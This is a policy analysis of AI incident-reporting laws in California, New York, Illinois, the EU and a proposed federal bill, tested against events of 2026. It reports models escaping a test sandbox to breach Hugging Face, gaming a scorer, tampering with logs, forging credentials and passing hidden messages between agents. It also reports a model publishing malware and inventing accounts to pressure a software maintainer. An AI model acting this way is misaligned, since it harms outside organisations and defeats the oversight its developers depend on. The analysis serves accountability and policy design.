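Under the EU code, the first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. If the provider does not yet know some of these details, it may say so. The Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

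In their 2025 paper *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, Dixon and Frase proposed standard fields for the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. The EU's list covers most of these fields. The states' short form is defensible for the first few hours of an emergency, when engineers need to focus on the response, but only if a fuller report follows.

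### Deadlines and the words that start them

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but the period begins at a different point in each state. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from an incident has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Moran's bill would allow seven days and require faster reports of imminent or ongoing danger. The EU code sets four deadlines, ranging from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

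Suppose a developer's staff discover an event at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, and its lawyers judge it reportable at noon on Friday 5 March. The table shows the deadline for each possible starting date. The EU rows apply only if the event caused the harm in question, and the row for Moran's bill applies only if Congress has passed it.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Due if it starts on 1 March | Due if it starts on 5 March |
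|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | 16 March | 20 March |
| New York | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 4 March, noon | 8 March, noon |
| Illinois | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 4 March, noon | 8 March, noon |
| All three states, imminent danger | Discovering that an incident poses the danger | 24 hours | 2 March, noon | 6 March, noon |
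| Moran's bill | Knowing or reasonably believing that reportable activity occurred | 7 days | 8 March | 12 March |
| EU, critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days | 3 March | 7 March |
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | 6 March | 10 March |
| EU, death | Same | 10 days | 11 March | 15 March |
| EU, other serious harm | Same | 15 days | 16 March | 20 March |

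In California, the deadline is most naturally read as 16 March, because the text refers to discovery and not to a later legal judgment. A company could argue that it had not discovered a *critical safety incident* until it recognised the event as one, which would give it until 20 March, but a careful company would file by the 16th.

In Illinois, the deadline depends on when the staff had sufficient facts. If the logs they read on 1 March already contained everything important, the report was due on 4 March, the day before the lawyers finished. If a decisive test result arrived at noon on 3 March, the report was due at noon on 6 March. The deadline is 8 March only if the company lacked sufficient facts until 5 March.

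New York's law joins its two triggers with "or" and does not say which prevails. If a developer could pick the later one, the reasonable-belief trigger would hardly ever matter, since a company normally has the facts before it makes a determination. The better reading is therefore that the earlier trigger starts the clock, so New York's report would also be due on 4 March if the facts were sufficient on 1 March. The original version of the law started the clock when a developer learned of the incident or of sufficient facts, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendments added the word "determination", so a developer whose committee is slow to decide could argue that it has more time.

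Under Moran's wording, the deadline seems to depend on what the developer actually believed. A company that had the facts on 1 March but reached its conclusion on 5 March could claim a deadline of 12 March. The Illinois test is whether the facts would justify the belief, which makes it harder for a company to extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

In the EU, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider knows its model was involved, regardless of when it reaches a legal judgment. For a death, the provider has ten days. If it learns of the death on 1 March but only connects it to the model on 5 March, the report is due on 15 March.

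The state laws also leave open whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see a problem days before anyone in the legal department does. For ordinary 30-day reports on medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a manufacturer aware of an event as soon as any of its employees is.

The 24-hour rule has a gap that legislators may not have intended. It applies only to a "critical safety incident", and most kinds of incident that qualify require death, injury or other harm to have already occurred. If a developer learned that a customer was about to release a pathogen made with its model's help, it might have nothing to report under this rule until somebody fell ill. Most companies would call the police anyway, but the statute should require them to.

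A federal law might not replace the state deadlines with a single one. Each state allows officials to accept compliance with a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. Moran's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, so a federal report might satisfy California but not New York. The FRONTIER Act would avoid that problem by using Illinois's 72-hour wording.

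### Updates, causes and lessons

All three states allow a developer to amend its first report when it learns more, but none requires it. This is a poor match for a 72-hour deadline, because few companies will know the cause of a complicated failure that soon. New York could receive a prompt report with little detail and never find out why the incident happened.

The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If a provider filed its first report on 11 March and resolved the incident on 1 May, it would have to file an update by 8 April and a final report by 30 June. The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Moran's bill also requires updates when material information becomes available.

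Requiring companies to update their reports does not guarantee that the updates will be honest. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of both its first report to the federal road-safety regulator and its ten-day update, and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The update still gave the regulator a second document to compare with the video.

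None of these AI laws creates an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes. The company involved normally writes the analysis, and officials decide whether to believe it. This is reasonable for minor incidents, because the company knows its system best, but it would be much harder to justify after a disaster.

Lessons from incidents reach other developers slowly. The three states plan only anonymized yearly summaries, while Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn. If one company finds a way for models to switch off a common monitoring tool, its competitors need a technical warning within days. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also identify clear gaps in how the 24 countries they assessed learn from past incidents and exchange risk information across borders.

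Officials will need a rule for deciding which incident reports to read first. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists this among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. A sensible rule would start with faults that could also affect another company's model, because a quick warning can then prevent a second incident.

### Near misses

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Providers have to mention near misses only when they report an actual incident and see a pattern connected to it. The state laws do not use the term, but their deception clause covers one kind of near miss.

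Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and happen earlier. If one near miss in 50 turned into an injury, a regulator that collected only injury reports would miss, on average, 49 warnings before the first report. Singer and colleagues describe documented cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. Many such cases would fall outside the states' definitions if no one was injured.

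Aviation is the best-known precedent. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system, funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA and airlines about hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database.

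The FAA had started its own version a year earlier but handed the job to NASA because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA also promised to waive penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot had filed a report within ten days, though the promise excludes crimes and accidents.

NASA warns that aviation safety reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. The reports are useful for finding hazards such as a confusing runway sign, but they are a poor measure of whether flying became safer last year.

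Moran's bill has the most precise near-miss clause of the current proposals. It covers serious events that were reasonably likely to happen and that only luck or an outsider prevented. If a model helped someone plan an attack on a power grid, and the attack failed because the operator happened to be replacing the equipment that day, the developer would have to report it. The clause would not apply if the developer's own filter had blocked the plan.

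That excludes the huge number of harmful requests that safeguards block every day. But it also excludes cases where a user gets past four safeguards before a fifth stops them, which other developers would want to know about. A voluntary reporting channel would suit those cases.

### Too few reports or too many

Voluntary reporting can fail badly, as it did for medical devices. The General Accounting Office found in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices.

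Legal duties helped, but manufacturers still miss their deadlines. They usually have 30 days to report an event to the FDA after learning of it. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues found that about 9% of manufacturers' reports took more than 180 days.

American AI laws make the mistake of requiring only developers to report incidents. A hospital that uses a frontier model may see a failure first, but SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents but sets penalties only for large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

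Banks, by contrast, tend to report too much. They must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, which received about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' value, since investigators also search the database without telling the banks. A bank risks a large fine for missing a suspicious customer and very little for reporting an innocent one, so it reports when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts has shown in a formal model that raising fines can make such reports less informative, because the important ones become harder to find.

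Moran's bill could produce the same result. It sets no minimum severity for reporting a model's attempts to get around safeguards, and the maximum penalty is $2 million for each day a violation continues. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even at a rate of 0.001%, a company that monitored 100 million completions a month would find 1,000 such events. The Commerce Department could reduce the number of reports by letting developers combine minor events into a monthly report, if it interpreted the seven-day rule loosely enough to allow this.

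Crash reporting rules for automated vehicles suggest a better way to define what triggers a report. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report specified crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so nobody has to decide first whether the software caused the crash. NHTSA originally required reports of the most serious crashes within a day, but extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

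Incident counts are easy to misread even when the reporting trigger is clear. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273, about 70%, involved Teslas. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these figures. Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road, and the cars sent it crash data automatically, while some competitors relied on customers to report crashes.

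An AI developer with excellent monitoring would find and report more incidents than one with hardly any, and so could look less safe. Incident forms should therefore ask how the company detected the event and how much activity it monitors. The AI laws could also use plainer reporting triggers, such as an unauthorised person copying the weights, which an engineer can check. Whether a catastrophic risk has "materially increased" is a matter of opinion that a company can debate for weeks.

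### Using a report against its author

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Their framework treats a system's purpose as a design choice, along with who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters are anonymous. Purpose matters most for legal protection. A system can promise not to punish the people who report if it exists to help engineers learn, but it can't promise them much if it exists to hold companies responsible.

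The states exempt incident reports from public-records requests but do not bar officials from using them against the developer. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue for violations of the Act. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the report's "short and plain statement" as brief as they can.

The EU code gives developers a little more reassurance by recognising that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but the Commission can still investigate what the report describes. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this approach to European data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a sanction, and doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

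Moran's bill gives the most protection to developers that report incidents. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or punish that developer. Prosecutors and victims could still rely on facts they found independently, and officials could use the report to reduce a danger or enforce the reporting duty.

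The ban on using a report to "regulate" whoever filed it goes too far. If a developer reported that its safeguards had failed, officials could use the information to "mitigate" the risk but not to regulate the company, and the developer's lawyers would argue that an order to fix the safeguards was regulation. Moran's protection is also much broader than aviation's, which covers inadvertent mistakes, mostly by individuals, and excludes accidents. It would protect a large company's report about an event that had killed people.

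Removing names from reports will not be enough to protect those who report near misses in AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but the chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only about five to 15 providers. A description detailed enough to help other engineers will often identify the company, so those who report near misses need a legal promise that their reports will not be used in enforcement, as well as confidentiality. Lawmakers could make that promise for prompt reports of events in which nobody was hurt, and still allow reports of deaths and injuries to be used in enforcement.

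## Testing the incident rules on the events of 2026

Four events that came to light in the second half of 2026 show how the incident definitions apply in practice. In two of them, models broke into other organisations' systems during tests run by the models' developers. In the third, a government test also affected a real software project. The fourth was a theft by human hackers who took over an AI tool.

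### What happened

In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and on a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that it had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of their closed environment and inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into it between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator-level access to one computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

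OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. A research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

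Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

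In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Futurism reported the same month that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

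### SB 53, clause by clause

| Event | Death or bodily injury? | Catastrophic risk materialised? | Model deceived its developer to subvert controls? | Evaluation exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | None known | No on a narrow reading; arguable on a broad one | Probably | Probably does not apply |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | None known | No | No sign of it | Not reached |
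| UK institute's test | None | No | It deceived a maintainer, not Anthropic | Not reached |
| Binance theft | None known | The loss is large enough, but the cause probably does not fit | No sign of it | No evaluation took place |

The first column rules out two of California's four kinds of incident, stolen weights and loss of control, because both require a death or an injury.

Binance is the only case in which the loss clearly exceeds $1 billion. California's law covers intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency should qualify. But the loss must also come from a frontier model acting in one of the listed ways. If human hackers directed the theft, the model was not attacking or stealing "with no meaningful human oversight". A lawyer could instead argue that the model evaded the control of its user, Binance. That seems strained, since "evading" suggests something the model did, and here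 the hackers took control of it. An outsider would first need to know whether the tool ran on a frontier model and how much it contributed to the theft.

In the Hugging Face breach, models carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control. That fits two of the listed kinds of conduct, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage near $1 billion. On the broader reading, a smaller harm counts if the risk behind it was catastrophic, so the answer depends on what the models could have done with their access. They changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the proposal was closed without a release. Only the two companies can judge how close that came to harming the many developers who rely on the platform.

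#### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The deception clause is the most likely ground for saying that OpenAI should have reported. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Within four hours, the models had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A scoring program is arguably neither a "control" nor "monitoring", but logs are plainly part of monitoring. The models also forged credentials that one of OpenAI's internal systems accepted.

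OpenAI could answer that all this happened during an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exception applies only to the deception clause, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym was designed to make models exploit weaknesses in the targets it gave them. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions "unintended", which makes it hard to argue that the company designed the test to produce them.

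Some of the earlier behaviour occurred during training runs rather than evaluations, so the exception cannot cover it. In May, models in training began leaving each other notes through a shared internal service and found a way onto the internet. However, secret notes between models do not obviously deceive the developer.

The hardest element to settle is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", which supports reporting it. The argument against reporting is that the models were trying to get test answers and showed no sign of trying to cause damage. Someone with the full logs could estimate how far they would have gone. On the public evidence, the breach was probably reportable, but a court could reasonably disagree.

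Cal OES disagreed. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told legislators on 10 August that the breach did not meet the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The discussion that followed was about deaths and dollar amounts, and nobody raised the deception clause. The independent findings about log tampering came out more than two weeks later. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the clause.

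#### Why Anthropic's cases are easier

Mythos 5 disguised malware as an ordinary software package, but the people it fooled were outside Anthropic. Anthropic says that it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own and no deliberate attempt to escape. If that is right, the deception clause does not apply, because it requires deception "against the frontier developer", and the evaluation exception is irrelevant. The public cannot check most of this account, because Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

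The rules also may not have covered every model. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models was not a frontier model. If she meant the term in its legal sense, SB 53 would have encouraged but not required a report about that model, whatever it had done.

The UK test falls outside California's deception clause because of the same wording. The model clearly used deception when it invented people to manipulate a maintainer, but the clause covers only deception aimed at the developer.

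### Where the EU definition and Moran's bill differ

The EU would treat the Binance theft differently because its definition of a serious incident does not require the model to have acted without human oversight. An indirect link to serious harm to property is enough under that definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance. If the hijacked tool ran on a model with systemic risk, the provider would probably have to report to the AI Office once it learned of the connection. The provider might never learn of the connection unless Binance told it.

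Whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies depends largely on what data the models read. They read rows from private datasets, and if those rows contained personal information, the breach may have infringed European laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI says it found no evidence of broad access to customer data, but this does not establish whether the rows contained personal information. It is also unclear whether the database that Opus 4.7 reached contained any. The UK test would not qualify because it caused no harm.

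OpenAI might also argue that the EU duty does not apply to a model it never released. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as a gap in the Act, since the reporting duty begins when a provider places a model on the market. But the argument would cover only part of the breach, because according to the technical report, GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied rows from a private dataset.

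Representative Moran's bill would produce more reports. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that he introduced it on 25 June and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so it did not apply to any of these events. If it had been in force and covered these models, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. The bill exempts only behaviour that an evaluation "solely" elicited, and that test would be hard to meet because the models had already evaded their controls in training.

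The bill could also have produced a warning before the breach. According to the technical report, an OpenAI team noticed the models' notes and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. Moran's seven-day reporting deadline would have fallen in early June, more than five weeks before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department would have done anything useful with the warning.

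Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. The tests were designed to make models break into systems, and Anthropic could argue that the safeguards in its released products would have blocked the attacks. A model that believes it is in a simulation is also arguably not attempting *unauthorised* access. Opus 4.7 is the exception because it identified the system as real and kept going, although in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

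Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test would probably be reportable. The institute reported in October that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. That makes it difficult to dismiss the behaviour as a product of the test. The Binance theft probably falls outside the bill, because people carried out the evasion.

### What the authorities received

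It is not publicly known whether any developer reported any of the four events to Cal OES. When a legislator asked Snow on 10 August whether the state's portal had received any reports, he replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. He had said earlier that the information came from voluntary public disclosure. His statements suggest that neither company had filed, but he did not say so, and nobody else can check because filings are confidential. If the deception clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it linked its models to the breach, its report was due on 4 August.

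It is also not known whether the EU AI Office received a report on any of the four events. It did receive one from OpenAI about a fifth. In the spring, the company's models took over a dormant German wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages. The Commission confirmed the filing but would not give its date, according to TNW. Outside researchers had found the wiki before OpenAI said anything publicly.

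Other authorities knew something about these events. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with government authorities. In the UK test, a government body ran the experiment.

The public learned a great deal from the companies themselves, without any known filing under SB 53. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, three days after contacting the affected organisations. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Snow that these accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She is very likely right, because California's form has only four short fields.

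But voluntary disclosure depended on luck. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company went looking only because of OpenAI's announcement. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside inquiry into its breach. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it had responded, and the period they covered began after the first signs in May. A regulator would need to establish what OpenAI's managers knew, and when, to decide when the company "discovered" the incident.

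### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposes that developers monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". It defines such incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security. The company had opposed SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047.

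The proposal addresses a weakness in SB 53, which contains no monitoring duty. In the quoted passage, though, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor and does not mention a duty to report. If the legislature added a monitoring duty but did not change the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another breach like the Hugging Face one within minutes and still argue that it had no duty to report it to the state.

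OpenAI's experience also shows that detection is not enough. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, they found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They fixed the flaw and resumed cyber tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A useful amendment would therefore specify who must see such an alert and when a test must stop.

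The definition is both too narrow and too wide. It would probably not cover OpenAI's own German wiki incident, because messages on a public website do not expose anybody's confidential information. But because it includes the word "could", it might cover thousands of harmless test runs. Every time a model solves a realistic hacking exercise, it shows conduct that could get past a real company's defences.

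### Three wider definitions

| Definition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's intrusions | UK test | Binance | Likely number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, with no injury required (as in the FRONTIER Act) | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not | Very low |
| A model bypasses an outsider's security and exposes confidential information (adapted from OpenAI's proposal) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No, if limited to training and evaluation | Low |
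| Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access (as in Moran's bill) | Yes | Opus 4.7 probably; the others arguable | Probably | Probably not | High |

Dropping the injury condition is the smallest change, but it would shift the dispute to the meaning of "loss of control". John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the answer depends on several factors, including whether the model was pursuing the objective it had been given. By that standard, a model that breaks into another company to finish its assigned test might still be under control. Anthropic likewise describes its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could use arguments like these to claim that no loss of control had occurred.

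An engineer can check much more easily whether a model entered somebody else's system. Anthropic's search suggests that a rule based on this test would not overwhelm Cal OES with reports. The search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. OpenAI found more, including a small number in which models had used login details that their owners had accidentally left exposed online, but still far too few to overwhelm the agency.

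Moran's wording is the broadest and the most likely to produce too many reports, especially if developers have to count each model instance separately. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. An official would learn far less from separate reports on each agent than from one report on the whole episode. Attempts are even harder to count, since Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets in a single run.

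The best amendment would combine parts of both proposals. A developer would have to report whenever its model entered, or seriously tried to enter, a real system that the developer had no permission to use, whether in training, testing or ordinary use. This duty would apply regardless of harm or motive, and the developer would cover events with a common cause in one report. The rule would capture the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's intrusions, the UK test and probably the German wiki. Legislators could let developers save trivial cases, such as a scan that found nothing, for the quarterly summary.

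It would still leave out Binance, and stretching the definition of a rogue model to include a hijacked one would be a mistake. Binance could investigate the hijacking of its own tool, while the developer of the underlying model may have seen only ordinary customer requests. Any duty to report that kind of incident should fall on the company using the tool, which could also be required to tell the developer.

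## Choosing who receives the information

After deciding what developers must report, legislators have to decide who may read it. A full technical account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face would help another company fix the same vulnerability, but it would also help a criminal exploit it before it is fixed. Most proposals therefore give different readers different versions, which requires working out what each reader can do with the information.

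### Six kinds of reader

The public is the largest audience but can do the least with technical detail. Customers can switch products, and journalists can check a company's promises against its record, but both need short summaries they can compare. Publishing the tests themselves can be dangerous. A transcript may contain instructions that someone could follow, or show attackers which safeguards failed. It may also end up in the training data of later models. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes brought up details of a fictional scenario from an experiment on deceptive behaviour. It attributed this to the training data, which included about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment. A model could learn what a safety test looks like in the same way.

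A safety regulator can ask follow-up questions and seek penalties, so it needs nearly all the information, including commercial details that help explain a test result. The main danger is that it fails to protect this information. In January 2024 intruders got into an online system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to collect security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but it had to warn the plants that they might have done so. An archive of every frontier developer's known weaknesses would be at least as attractive a target.

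Security agencies can combine a developer's findings with secret intelligence, such as whether a hostile group is looking for the kind of help a model gives. They often need access to the model itself to run classified tests. But an agency that also spies may prefer to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the software flaws that went through its internal review. The makers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency withheld the rest for national security reasons. Its hacking tools later leaked, and in May 2017 attackers used one in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. The conflict between disclosing flaws and exploiting them will grow if models can find thousands of flaws.

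A business that builds on a model can add its own safeguards or change supplier. It needs to know what the model does badly and which of the developer's safeguards it can rely on, but rarely how the developer trained the model. A popular model may have many thousands of business customers, and a document sent to all of them is public in practice, even if their contracts require confidentiality.

Other developers can check whether their own models share a fault, but they need enough detail to reproduce it, which is often the detail a competitor most wants. Even learning that a rival has reached a capability can encourage a company to pursue it.

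Vetted researchers can catch mistakes that a company has missed or would rather not see. METR's researchers, for instance, could judge Anthropic's monitoring only because they read examples missing from the public report. Researchers also need the freedom to publish unwelcome conclusions, and a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid those likely to criticize it. The EU's Digital Services Act handles this well for large online platforms by having a national regulator decide which researchers qualify for access to data. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. University computers are usually easier to break into than an intelligence agency's, so researchers should study the most dangerous material on secure computers run by another organization.

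### What the existing laws allow

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But the California Legislature did not require anyone to check the redactions, and the developer does not have to send the full text to Cal OES. The attorney general could seek it in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect the missing passage. Filing full copies with the state would solve that problem and add to the archive that thieves might want. A right for officials to inspect the copy at the company's offices would be safer. (Trade secrets also have some constitutional protection, which limits what a state can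 force into the open.)

The redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state privately, and California exempts both from its public-records law. The legislature justified this by saying that these filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages for a while, but the exemption covers each filing in full and has no end date. Cal OES must also restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know".

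Cal OES or California's attorney general may send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to secrets and security. This power doesn't mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could show one to a federal biologist. It also doesn't list other states as recipients. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) will let New York's office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include California, and will require it to consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Neither state's provision mentions sharing reports with other developers or business customers, who may most need a warning.

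A report can also lose protection when it is shared with another agency. California exempts reports from its own public records law, but a copy held by a federal agency is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, which would protect many incident reports but perhaps not every part of them. New York's law keeps a report exempt after the office shares it, but a state law is unlikely to bind a federal agency.

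The New York office will be part of the Department of Financial Services and report to its superintendent, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. A regulator of banks and insurers is an unusual choice to oversee AI safety, but, as DWT points out, the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, and financial supervisors handle companies' secrets every day. It can also write rules to implement the law, whereas Cal OES has no such general power. A developer needs the New York office's agreement to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while in California the developer specifies the schedule itself. An advantage of an emergency agency like Cal OES is that its staff already know whom to call in a crisis.

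The EU divides the information by what each reader has to do. Developers prepare a full technical file for the AI Office, a shorter one for businesses that build on the model, and a summary of training content for the public. Signatories of the code of practice also promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential and to request only what they strictly need. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The American laws have no comparable deadline, so a report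 could stay with the first office that received it.

### Warnings between competitors

Developers already have one private channel among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced that all its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this arrangement works.

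The text of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is weaker than its announcement suggested. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who hosted the meeting, announced commitments to share alerts better after serious incidents. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". On who would tell whom, they only "recognize the value" of timely sharing, including between AI companies, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced.

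Most usefully, the signatories want to share information about "AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may be coming, even if no one has been hurt. Such a scheme would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The signatories also want to agree on how to classify incidents, so that companies would no longer have to work with differing definitions.

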